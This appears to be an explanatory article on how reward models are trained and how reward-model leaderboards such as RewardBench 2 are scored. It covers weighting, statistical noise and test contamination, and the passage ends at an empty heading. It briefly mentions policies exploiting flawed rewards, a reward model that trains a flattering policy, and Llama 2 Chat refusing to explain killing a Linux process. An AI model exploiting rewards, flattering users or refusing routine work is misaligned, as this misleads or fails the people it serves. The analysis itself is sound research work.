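# How well reward-model rankings predict the results of preference training

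## Reward models, preference labels and leaderboards

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to reflect how good the answer is. Developers use reward models in post-training, the stage that turns a language model that only continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Many of the qualities they want, such as clarity or tact, can't be measured with a formula, but people can compare two answers and pick the better one. A reward model learns from these comparisons and then scores answers that nobody has compared. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, and preference training is any training that moves the policy towards preferred answers. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

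Human comparisons are expensive. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Nathan Lambert treats a data contract of about $500,000 as small, and notes that many new teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead of human data. Teams that want a ready-made model can choose one from a public leaderboard. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a leaderboard that ranks reward models mainly by accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which a model scores the better answer above the others. Whether a high rank justifies training with a model depends on what the model's scores represent and how training uses them.

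### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The training data consist of preference pairs, each with two answers to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The marks can come from human annotators, an automatic check, or an LLM judge, which is a general language model prompted to compare or grade answers. Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models on one collection of about 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o and another of about 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. Lambert points out that both answers in a pair may be wrong, in which case the chosen one is only the less bad of the two.

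Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all reward models of this kind rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for a prompt $x$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

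where $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the first answer scores 1.2 and the second 0.2. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model puts the chance that the first answer is preferred at 73%. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

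$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

If the annotator in the example chose the first answer, the loss is 0.31 and training pushes the two scores a little further apart. If the annotator chose the second, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the scores in the other direction, almost three times as strongly.

A reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer that takes the model's internal state at the end of the answer as input and outputs a single number. Lambert gives code for this design in *Lecture 2* of a 2026 course on post-training. Developers typically train for only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting, although Malik and colleagues found that a second pass sometimes helped.

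The formula uses only the difference between two scores on the same prompt, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same 73% as 1.2 and 0.2. Training doesn't tie the scores on one prompt to those on another, so an answer that scores 4 on a cookery question isn't necessarily better than one that scores 2 on a legal question. A single score also reflects many factors. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among them, along with the annotator's culture and interface. The Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert calls "a useful approximation", also always puts answers in a consistent order, whereas people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

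### From scores to preference labels

A finished reward model can take over the annotator's job. The procedure, in its common form, runs as follows.

1. Sample several answers to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Score each answer with the reward model.
3. Mark a high scorer as chosen and a low scorer as rejected, and discard the rest.
4. Do the same for the other prompts, then train the policy on the resulting pairs.
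5. If the budget allows, sample fresh answers from the improved policy and start again.

The baseline in *BEACON* (2025), a paper on more efficient sampling, builds preference pairs by drawing 16 answers per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and scoring them with a published reward model from the Skywork series. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. If all 16 answers tie, the prompt is left out of that round. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, instead pairs the top-rated answer with a randomly picked lower-rated one. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), an in-house reward model scores sampled answers only for writing tasks, and annotators build the pairs for instruction-following constraints by hand.

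The source of the answers matters too. *DCRM* (2025) sorts common preference datasets by whether both answers come from the same model, and notes that some datasets with mixed sources assume the stronger model wrote the better answer. Lambert's textbook advises collecting answers from the policy itself or a closely related model, because models have different writing patterns and training works on the patterns the policy produces.

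Step 4 usually relies on direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma, Mitchell and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO trains the policy on preference pairs without a reinforcement-learning loop. Its derivation, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lays it out, begins with the goal of ordinary RLHF, which is to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before the training. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For any reward $r$, the policy that best meets this goal is

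$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference. What remains is a loss that contains only the probabilities of the chosen answer $y^+$ and the rejected answer $y^-$:

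$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(h(y^+) - h(y^-)\big), \qquad h(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training. At the start it equals the reference model, so $h$ is zero for both answers and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Training then makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The quantity $h$, or $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for short, is the implicit reward, which lets a DPO-trained policy label its own preference data.

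This DPO loss uses only the order in which the reward model ranks the two responses, not their scores. It therefore treats a pair with scores of 1.2 and 0.2 the same as a pair with scores of 9 and −3. If the order is wrong, the pair pushes the policy in the wrong direction, with the same weight whether the reward model's mistake was small or large.

### What best-of-N and PPO take from the same scores

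Best-of-N is simpler. The developer samples N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the top scorer:

$$\text{answer} = \arg\max_{j \in \{1,\dots,N\}} r(x, y_j)$$

The policy does not change, which is why Malik and colleagues class the technique as a way of spending more computation at the time of use. All it needs is the right top pick, and the order of the remaining answers has no effect. (Fine-tuning the policy on the winners turns best-of-N into rejection sampling, a training method.)

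Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning method and uses the scores as numbers. The policy produces a fresh answer, the reward model scores it, and the update makes answers that scored above expectation more likely and those that scored below it less likely, in steps kept deliberately small. The goal is the one from which DPO starts:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

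where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model.

Suppose one reward model gives four answers the scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and another gives the same answers 1.2, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.2. Both models pick the same best answer and, if the developer pairs the highest scorer with the lowest, produce the same training pair for DPO. The results would differ under PPO, because the second answer's reward is close to the best answer's under the first model but close to the worst answer's under the second. Multiplying every score by ten would keep the order the same but make the reward count ten times as much against the drift penalty. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so all of these reward models would have the same accuracy.

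### Reward models among other sources of reward

Developers now use several alternatives alongside trained reward models. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, they tend to use the program. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning in post-training, advises making a task checkable whenever possible. It says that a checker returns the same verdict every time and uses almost no compute, while a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that training can exploit. The guide leaves open-ended helpfulness to learned rewards.

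Rubrics have become common for open-ended tasks. A rubric splits quality into explicit criteria, an LLM judge grades the answer on each, and a formula combines the grades into one number. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), this method depends heavily on the quality of the judge. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek-V4's developers also report using a generative reward model, a language model that writes its assessment as text, for tasks that are hard to check. Many systems combine different kinds of reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which using checkable rewards for closed problems and rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone, and *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications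 for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes several hybrids of model judgements and program checks. According to the survey of rubric-guided training, laboratories document these practices only in part, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the labels at the leading developers still comes from conventional reward models.

LLM judges can also replace human annotators in labelling. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) uses one to label answers sampled from the current policy for repeated rounds of DPO. Lambert says in a lecture on reward models that judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on reward-model benchmarks but are cheaper to set up. The claim about performance may be out of date. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports an average of 89.4 for its rubric-based judge on four such benchmarks, against 84.3 for the strongest open reward model that outputs a single score, though these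 are its developers' own figures. Some leaderboards list both kinds of system side by side, so a developer who picks a judge by its rank, like one who picks a reward model that way, is assuming that rank predicts training results.

### The case for taking the top-ranked model

Set out in full, the reasoning behind that bet has four premises.

1. A leaderboard score measures how well a reward model judges answers.
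2. The order of the models on the leaderboard carries over to the developer's own prompts and to the answers of the developer's own policy.
3. Better labels train a better policy.
4. A policy with better scores on downstream evaluations, the tests of the trained model, is better aligned.

If all four hold, the top-ranked reward model should produce the best-aligned policy. Each is plausible, and each can fail while the others stand.

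The first fails if a model scores well for reasons other than quality, such as the correct answers in the test being longer. The second is harder to meet than it seems, because a leaderboard uses a fixed set of prompts and answers from many models (20 in the case of RewardBench 2), whereas a developer who samples 16 answers from one policy may get 16 variations on the same answer. Ranking answers that similar is a different skill from telling a strong model's answers from a weak model's.

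The third premise can fail because accuracy counts errors without regard to their kind. Scattered mistakes partly cancel over thousands of pairs, but a reward model that makes the same number of mistakes, all in favour of flattery, trains a flattering policy. The fourth premise depends on what the evaluations cover. Alignment quality means how far the trained model behaves as intended, which includes honesty, safety and fairness as well as task performance. Mathematics and coding tests measure little of that.

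A developer needs the third premise for PPO but not for best-of-N, which involves no training. A ranking could therefore be a good guide for best-of-N and a poor one for PPO. Malik and colleagues accept their own leaderboard as a guide to off-the-shelf models for best-of-N, but for PPO they recommend copying the top model's training recipe into one's own setup rather than downloading the model.

Lambert and Calandra (2023) described an early version of this problem in *The Alignment Ceiling*, calling it "objective mismatch". The term comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict its surroundings and then uses those predictions to plan. Researchers in that field had found that a more accurate predictor could produce a worse controller, because training had rewarded prediction and not control. Lambert and Calandra saw the same gap in RLHF, where a third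 set of measures complicates it further. Developers optimize the reward model for agreement with held-out preference data, optimize the policy for the reward model's score, and then judge the result by other measures. Lambert and Calandra wrote that it was "not proven" that these improve together. They added that reward models of the time typically reached no more than 60–75% accuracy on held-out preferences, and that those preferences came from a closed set of data unlike the requests of real users. They cited the chat version of Llama 2 as showing a symptom of the mismatch, because it refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine computing task.

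They wrote a position paper, with an argument and examples but no experiment to show how weak the links were. They also considered whether DPO removes the problem, and concluded that it combines reward and policy in one model but leaves the choice of preference data and the evaluation as uncertain as before. Combining them helps less when a separate reward model labels the DPO pairs, because that model's errors reach the policy through the labels. Lambert has since summarized the point by calling reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

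## How reward models are scored and ranked

Each test item on a reward-model leaderboard is a prompt with two or more answers, one of which the benchmark's builders have marked as the best. A reward model gets the item right if it gives the marked answer the highest score. The builders calculate each model's accuracy on each group of items, such as mathematics questions, then rank the models by their average accuracy across the groups.

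The averaging leaves room for choice. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, sorted 2,985 pairs of answers into four sections: ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. They added a fifth section of older preference test sets and gave it half the weight of the others, partly because they considered those sets noisy. Inside most sections every prompt counts the same, but in reasoning they raised the weight of 447 mathematics items until these counted as much as 984 coding items. The leader in their table, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, got its total like this:

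$$\frac{96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 \times 74.3}{4.5} = 89.0$$

The fifth section, which uses older test sets, changed the ranking. StableLM 2 12B Chat scored only 48.4 on those sets and came eighth overall, but it would have come sixth without them.

The top of the ranking also changed quickly. Starling-RM-34B led when the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) launched the leaderboard in 2024, according to Ai2's *RewardBench* announcement, but was fifth in the table that ArmoRM led. By August 2026, Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench* page, part of a database of benchmark results, covered 118 models. The lab had marked the benchmark as saturated, which generally means the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to tell them apart.

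### Where the answers come from

Three research groups published alternatives in October 2024. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) focuses on small errors and on style. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers 49 kinds of real-world request. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has one part based on human votes and another on checkable answers. RewardBench 2 followed in 2025.

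| Benchmark | Prompts | Answers | Basis for the better answer | Answers compared | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Existing evaluation sets | Often a strong model against a weak one, or correct code against buggy code | Known source or known error, with human checks | 2 | Weighted average of five sections |
| RM-Bench | Existing evaluation sets | Mostly GPT-4o on both sides, in three styles | Human checks, unit tests, reference answers | 2, nine times per prompt | Average of four domains |
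| RMB | Mainly real user requests | 14 models | Scores from GPT-4 | 2, or one winner against at least two others | Average of four parts: pairs and lists, each for helpfulness and harmlessness |
| PPE, human preference | Requests from users of Chatbot Arena, a public voting site | 20 models | 16,038 user votes | 2 | Accuracy over all votes except ties |
| PPE, correctness | Five existing benchmarks | 32 per prompt, all from one of four models | Each benchmark's own checker | 2, or up to 32 | Average of five benchmarks |
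| RewardBench 2 | About 70% unreleased user requests | 20 models, plus some human-written answers | Differs by domain | 4, or more in one domain | Average of six domains |

In some of RewardBench's chat items, the better answer comes from GPT-4 Turbo and the worse one from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. Liu and colleagues objected that a reward model can get such items right by recognizing the strong model's style. In RM-Bench they therefore took both answers from the same model wherever they could. For chat, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers. For mathematics and code, they sampled answers until they had one right and one wrong.

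Reward models can have difficulty telling a correct answer from a subtly wrong one. On a question about Schrödinger's cat, one reward model gave a correct answer 4.48 and a copy with one wrong word ("entanglement" for "superposition") 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer scored highest, at 4.66.

To measure this pull towards length and formatting, Liu and colleagues wrote every right and wrong answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and lists. Comparing each right version with each wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt. *AdaJudge* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark, describes three accuracy scores: easy, where the right answer has the more elaborate style; normal, where the styles match; and hard, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. In the original tests, a leading Skywork reward model averaged 70.1%, but Liu and colleagues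 report 46.6% for Skywork on the hard comparisons, below the 50% expected from guessing.

PPE's correctness part is closer to what a developer does when labelling a policy's own answers. Frick and colleagues drew 32 answers per prompt from one model and, with a few exceptions, kept only prompts where 10% to 90% of the answers were right. The model made these errors in the course of answering, whereas the errors in RM-Bench's chat items were inserted deliberately. While building RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues found that reward models had more trouble with errors in ordinary answers than with errors a model had been told to make.

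PPE's large answer sets also allow a test that isn't possible with pairs. Frick and colleagues took the answer that a reward model scored highest out of 1, then out of 2, and so on up to 32, and checked each time whether it was correct. A larger set is more likely to contain a correct answer, but also more likely to contain a wrong one that the reward model scores highly. On one set of coding problems, many reward models selected a correct answer less often as the number of answers grew.

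### Correct answers and preferred answers

The benchmarks also differ in what counts as a win. On a mathematics item with a reference answer, the reward model wins if it scores a correct answer above an incorrect one, while on an item labelled by vote, it wins if it scores the voter's preferred answer higher. A voter may prefer a wrong answer because it is better presented, and two voters may disagree about the same pair. Checkable tasks, however, leave out much of what people care about in an answer, such as its tone.

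The same accuracy means different things on human preference data and on mathematics. Lambert and colleagues note that accuracy on older preference test sets has a ceiling of roughly 60–70% because annotators disagree. The highest accuracy on PPE's human votes was 68.6%, from an ensemble of LLM judges. That may be close to the best possible result on such data, whereas the same score on mathematics would mean that the reward model got almost a third of the comparisons wrong.

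RMB's labels come from GPT-4, which first listed five features that a good answer to the request should have, then scored each answer on a five-point scale. When Zhou and colleagues had people compare 200 sampled pairs, GPT-4's choices matched theirs on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. A reward model that always agreed with the human annotators would therefore be marked wrong on roughly a quarter of the items. GPT-4o, a later model from the same developer, came first on RMB, and some of its lead may come from preferences it shares with GPT-4.

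The choice between the two kinds of test appears to matter more when poor reward models are left out of the comparison. Malik and colleagues ran several benchmarks on 17 reward models they had trained. Scores on RewardBench 2, which is meant to measure correctness, had a correlation of 0.95 with PPE's correctness scores and 0.89 with PPE's human-preference scores, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. But three of the 17 were poor models included as controls, some of them trained on deliberately reversed preferences, and such extreme cases inflate a correlation. For the other 14, the correlations calculated from the published scores are about 0.81 for correctness and only 0.46 for human preference. Fourteen models from one laboratory are a small sample, but among reward models good enough to use, a high correctness score appears to be a weak guide to agreement with human voters.

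### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. The programme of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, lists the paper by Malik and colleagues as *RewardEval*, while an online anthology uses its original name.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer correct | How the builders checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | No factual errors | Two LLM judges had to agree |
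| Precise instruction following | 160 | Meets an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | A program, then manual review |
| Math | 183 | The right result | Majority vote among model answers, then manual review |
| Safety | 450 | Helps or declines as written guidelines require | GPT-4o with rubrics, then manual review |
| Focus | 495 | Responds to the actual question | By construction, without checks of individual items |
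| Ties | 102 | Any of several valid answers | Manual review |

Malik and colleagues class all of this as accuracy on correct answers, but the evidence behind the labels varies. A program can check whether a text contains the letter u. For factuality, GPT-4o sorted the answers and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four. The builders dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed, but an error that both missed would remain. In safety, the answer marked correct for a request for instructions on building a homemade tattoo gun is a refusal, and that label depends on a view about how cautious a model should be. For Focus, the builders had a language model alter each question slightly and used answers to the altered versions as the wrong ones. For example, the correct answer to one question covers the arguments for and against using the atomic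 bomb in 1945, while a wrong answer covers the long-term environmental effects.

The answers come from many models because reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on. The exception is precise instruction following, where all four answers to a prompt come from one model. If they came from different models, a well-written answer that breaks the prompt's constraint might be compared with a poor one that meets it, and it would be unclear which should score higher.

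In every domain except Ties, an item has one correct answer and three wrong ones. According to Ai2's text on the leaderboard, the correct answer has to outscore all three. One item gives the angles of a triangle as 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what kind of triangle it is. The correct answer is that it is acute and scalene, and the three wrong answers call it obtuse. Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

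| Answer | Invented score |
|---|---|
| Acute and scalene (correct) | 2.1 |
| Obtuse, first version | 2.3 |
| Obtuse, second version | 1.4 |
| Obtuse, third version | −0.5 |

The result is zero because a wrong answer received the highest score. Comparing the correct answer with each of the three wrong ones separately would have given two wins out of three from the same scores.

A reward model that scored answers at random would pick the best of four 25% of the time and the better of two 50% of the time. An accuracy of 70% is therefore 60% of the way from chance to a perfect score with four answers, but only 40% with two.

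Comparing the right answer with several wrong ones also makes the test harder. If a reward model had an independent 80% chance of scoring the right answer above each of three wrong ones, it would score it above all three only 51% of the time. On RMB, GPT-4o got 81.5% of the helpfulness pairs right but put the best answer above every other answer in only 63.9% of the lists. RewardBench 2 scores average about 20 points lower than RewardBench scores, and part of that drop probably comes from the number of answers rather than from any difference in the material.

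The Ties domain covers questions with several equally good answers, and it is the only part of the benchmark where the size of the scores matters as well as their order. One prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow." Suppose two reward models score five possible answers:

| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Red (correct) | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| Green (correct) | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Violet (correct) | 2.4 | 2.0 |
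| Brown (wrong) | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Grey (wrong) | 0.3 | −1.0 |

The accuracy part of the score requires every correct answer to score higher than every wrong one, and both models meet this requirement. The other part requires the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one to be larger than the spread among the correct answers. Model A passes, with a gap of 1.2 and a spread of 0.7, but Model B fails, with a gap of 0.5 and a spread of 3.0. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten would change neither result, because the gap and the spread would both grow tenfold.

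In reinforcement learning, Model B would reward the policy more for switching from violet to red than from brown to violet, and the policy might end up answering "red" every time. Malik and colleagues combine the two parts into a weighted domain score but do not give the weights in the paper.

### LLM judges in the same table

An LLM judge produces text, so a benchmark needs a rule for turning its verdicts into wins. Malik and colleagues tried two. In one, the judge sees the prompt with all four answers and names the best. In the other, it rates each answer separately from 1 to 10, and the ratings count as scores. Judges often gave several answers the same rating, so a judge earns half a point when the correct answer ties for the top rating with one other answer, a third when it ties with two, and a quarter when all four tie. Stanford's page on Malik and colleagues' benchmark shows such fractions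 in about 2% of individual results.

The published table gives the better of the two results for each judge, so each judge had two chances at a good score. A judge that picks the best of four answers can also compare them side by side, while a conventional reward model scores each answer separately. The safety filters of commercial models may have lowered some judges' scores, because these filters can block the test requests.

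A judge's instructions can affect its score as much as the choice of model. On PPE's correctness part, Claude 3.5 averaged 68% and ranked second of sixteen entries with the instructions from one existing benchmark, but averaged 59% and ranked thirteenth with those from another. Judges cannot easily rank 32 answers at once, so Frick and colleagues drew five pairs of one right and one wrong answer from each set and gave the same pairs to judges and reward models.

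### The latest standings and the effect of domain weights

The revised paper by Malik and colleagues, as it stood in April 2026, has the most recent full results for RewardBench 2. These are the top ten. Asterisks mark LLM judges, and the domains are ordered from largest to smallest.

| Model | Average | Focus | Factuality | Safety | Math | Precise instructions | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
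| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 98.4 | 84.6 | 96.7 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B* | 82.1 | 96.8 | 87.2 | 91.3 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 90.1 |
| LMUnit-Llama-3.1-70B* | 80.5 | 97.0 | 84.6 | 90.7 | 71.6 | 48.8 | 90.6 |
| PGRM | 80.0 | 94.2 | 79.4 | 92.9 | 74.0 | 50.6 | 88.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro* | 79.5 | 80.5 | 75.5 | 88.1 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 81.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 96.4 | 79.9 | 94.0 | 77.0 | 50.0 | 72.9 |
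| Gemini 2.5 Flash* | 77.7 | 84.1 | 67.4 | 90.9 | 85.2 | 57.5 | 80.9 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 95.4 | 78.5 | 95.8 | 70.0 | 37.2 | 83.2 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5 | 90.3 | 74.1 | 96.4 | 69.9 | 41.9 | 86.2 |
| Claude Opus 4* | 76.5 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 89.5 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 83.7 |

The general-purpose judges in this table date from 2025, so it doesn't show how newer ones would score. By August 2026, Stanford's database had RewardBench 2 results for 188 models and listed the benchmark as not saturated.

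A model with 8 billion parameters ranked first, ahead of several about nine times its size. It has the best score in only two of the six domains, precise instructions and Focus, and is 12 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro on mathematics.

Each domain contributes one sixth of the average, whatever its size. One Ties prompt therefore counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt, and one precise-instruction prompt about three times as much. This weighting affects the order of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which are next to each other in the table. Gemini is well ahead in mathematics, precise instructions and Ties, the three smallest domains. Skywork leads in Factuality, Safety and Focus, which make up about three quarters of the prompts. With equal domain weights, Gemini scores 79.5 and Skywork 78.4. If every prompt counted equally, Skywork would score 84.4 and Gemini 80.4.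 The change in weighting alone causes this reversal, not sampling error or leaked test prompts.

Neither weighting is more correct, because the number of prompts in a domain depends partly on how many good ones the benchmark's builders could make. A developer can instead weight the published domain scores by intended use. For a policy used only for mathematics and following exact instructions, in equal measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro would average about 76 and the top-ranked Skywork model about 72.

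## How much a difference in rank means

Changing the domain weights can reverse two neighbours on a leaderboard, and so can changing the prompts. RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 of the many prompts its builders might have collected, and another set of the same kind would have given every reward model a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of these chance differences. For an average over six equally weighted domains it is

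$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{6}\sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{6} \frac{p_d\,(1-p_d)}{n_d}}$$

where $p_d$ is the share of items a model gets right in domain $d$ and $n_d$ is the number of prompts there. The formula treats Ties as plain accuracy, although its real score also depends on the gaps between scores. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads the published table with 84.1, the standard error is 1.1 points. For a model at 72.8 it is 1.2. The three smallest domains hold under a quarter of the prompts but carry half the weight, and they account for about nine tenths of the leader's error variance.

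The 95% range for the leader's score runs from about 82 to 86. Comparing two models combines the errors in both scores. If each model had answered its own set of prompts, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.5 points, and a gap would need to be about 3 points to pass a 95% test. The leader's 2.0-point lead over the second model would fall short of that. The models in eighth to fifteenth place are all within 1.4 points of one another, so their order may be mostly noise. The 11-point gap between 84.1 and 72.8 is far too large to be due to chance.

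### Paired comparisons and the luck of the leader

All the models answer the same prompts, which allows a sharper test. It compares two models only on the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong, because the rest give no evidence about which model is better.

Suppose that model A gets 380 of the 475 factuality prompts right and model B gets 366, a gap of 2.9 points. If the two results are treated as separate samples, the gap has a standard error of 2.7 points, so it looks like noise. But if the models differ on only 40 prompts and A gets 27 of those right, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time, which is decent evidence that A is better at this kind of prompt. If they differed on 200 prompts and A got 107 of those right, the gap would still be 2.9 points, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of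 the time.

Developers can't distinguish these cases using a leaderboard that shows only averages. Stanford AIMS Lab has released item-level results for 188 models on 1,824 items from the benchmark by Malik and colleagues, so a developer can run the paired test on any two of them.

The top-ranked model's score is more likely to be too high than too low, because errors that raise a model's score also help it reach first place. If 100 equally good models were tested with independent errors of 1.1 points, the best score would on average be about 2.8 points too high. The excess is probably smaller in real rankings, where models differ in quality and are tested on the same prompts.

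Selection also happens before a model reaches the leaderboard. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models and list the best run for each combination of starting model and data. Scores vary between runs even when the training setup is the same. Two of their models with the same starting model, data, learning rate and number of passes scored 72.9 and 71.9, and another such pair scored 60.0 and 59.1. A developer who copies the recipe of a top model could land a point away from the published score just because the training run was different.

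### Fitting to the test

More prompts would reduce the sampling error, but they would not remove the advantage of tuning a reward model to a particular benchmark. Malik and colleagues compared scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench and found less agreement for outside models than for their own, which they had tuned for downstream performance or trained as experiments. They read this as a sign of potential "metric capture", meaning that developers had pursued the old score until it became a less useful measure.

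The evidence for this is indirect. The two versions had a correlation of 0.97 across 17 of their own models, and about 0.90 without the three deliberately poor ones. But many outside models have scores near the top of RewardBench, and a narrow range of scores weakens a correlation even if nobody has tuned anything. Shared base models and training data may also have an effect. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data.

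The best-documented overlap between training and test data involves the first Skywork models, one of which led RewardBench in October 2024. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes their training set of about 80,000 preference pairs from public datasets. About 5,400 of the training prompts shared at least seven consecutive words with a RewardBench prompt, and 673 of the 2,985 RewardBench prompts overlapped with a training prompt in this way.

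Lambert published the matching script and a breakdown of the matches under his username, natolambert, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. The matches included 233 of the 447 mathematics items and 297 of the 984 coding items. Some looked like the same prompt, such as a request to play "20 Questions" about the user's personality, although seven shared words can be just a stock phrase. Most of the overlap came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset with prompts that a Llama model generated from an empty conversation. Lambert suspected that Meta had trained that model on some of the same prompts.

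Skywork removed the Magpie Ultra pairs that matched RewardBench prompts and retrained. This cut the number of overlapping training prompts to 445, though 460 RewardBench prompts still had a match in the training data. The scores rose slightly, from 93.8 to 94.3 for the larger model and from 92.5 to 93.1 for the smaller one. If the overlap had inflated the original scores, the retrained models should have scored lower.

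One likely reason they didn't is that the overlap was in the prompts, and training on a question with different answers doesn't teach a reward model which of the test answers is labeled "chosen". Liu and colleagues themselves guessed that the preferences in many of the removed pairs conflicted with RewardBench's.

The same script found matches for 800 RewardBench prompts in Preference 700K and for 381 in Nectar, two datasets that many open reward models were trained on. The leaderboard's maintainers added a flag for models known to have trained on the affected Skywork data. After further filtering, the Skywork team trained a model that scored 96.8 on RewardBench, but did not release it at the time. Liu and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether such scores came from overfitting or from a better reward signal.

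The second Skywork series brought a new dispute in July 2025. Its developers trained the main models on 26 million pairs selected from 40 million public ones. For an experimental model, they added pairs from the rejected remainder, with the labels reversed. That model had the highest average over seven benchmarks, 88.6, against 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model in the comparison. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Wang (2025) argued that a lead on every benchmark was suspicious because the benchmarks often disagree. Wang reported a correlation of only 0.03 between scores on RewardBench 2 and PPE's human votes in Skywork's own comparison. Skywork had not released the training data, so outsiders could not check it for test items.

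Wang therefore looked for indirect evidence in JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions. The prompts in its knowledge section instruct the model to repeat the letter of its answer five times, which has no bearing on whether the answer is correct. Wang deleted this instruction and the repeated letters from all 154 items. The experimental model's accuracy fell by 13.6 points, from 80.5% to 66.9%, while four other Skywork models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points.

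The excess drop is about a dozen items, and Wang describes the test as imperfect. The test also doesn't suggest contamination in the model that leads the RewardBench 2 table, which was one of the four others and lost 4.6 points. Contamination is a less plausible explanation for that model's lead because RewardBench 2 came out only a month before the Skywork report.

### Rewritten items

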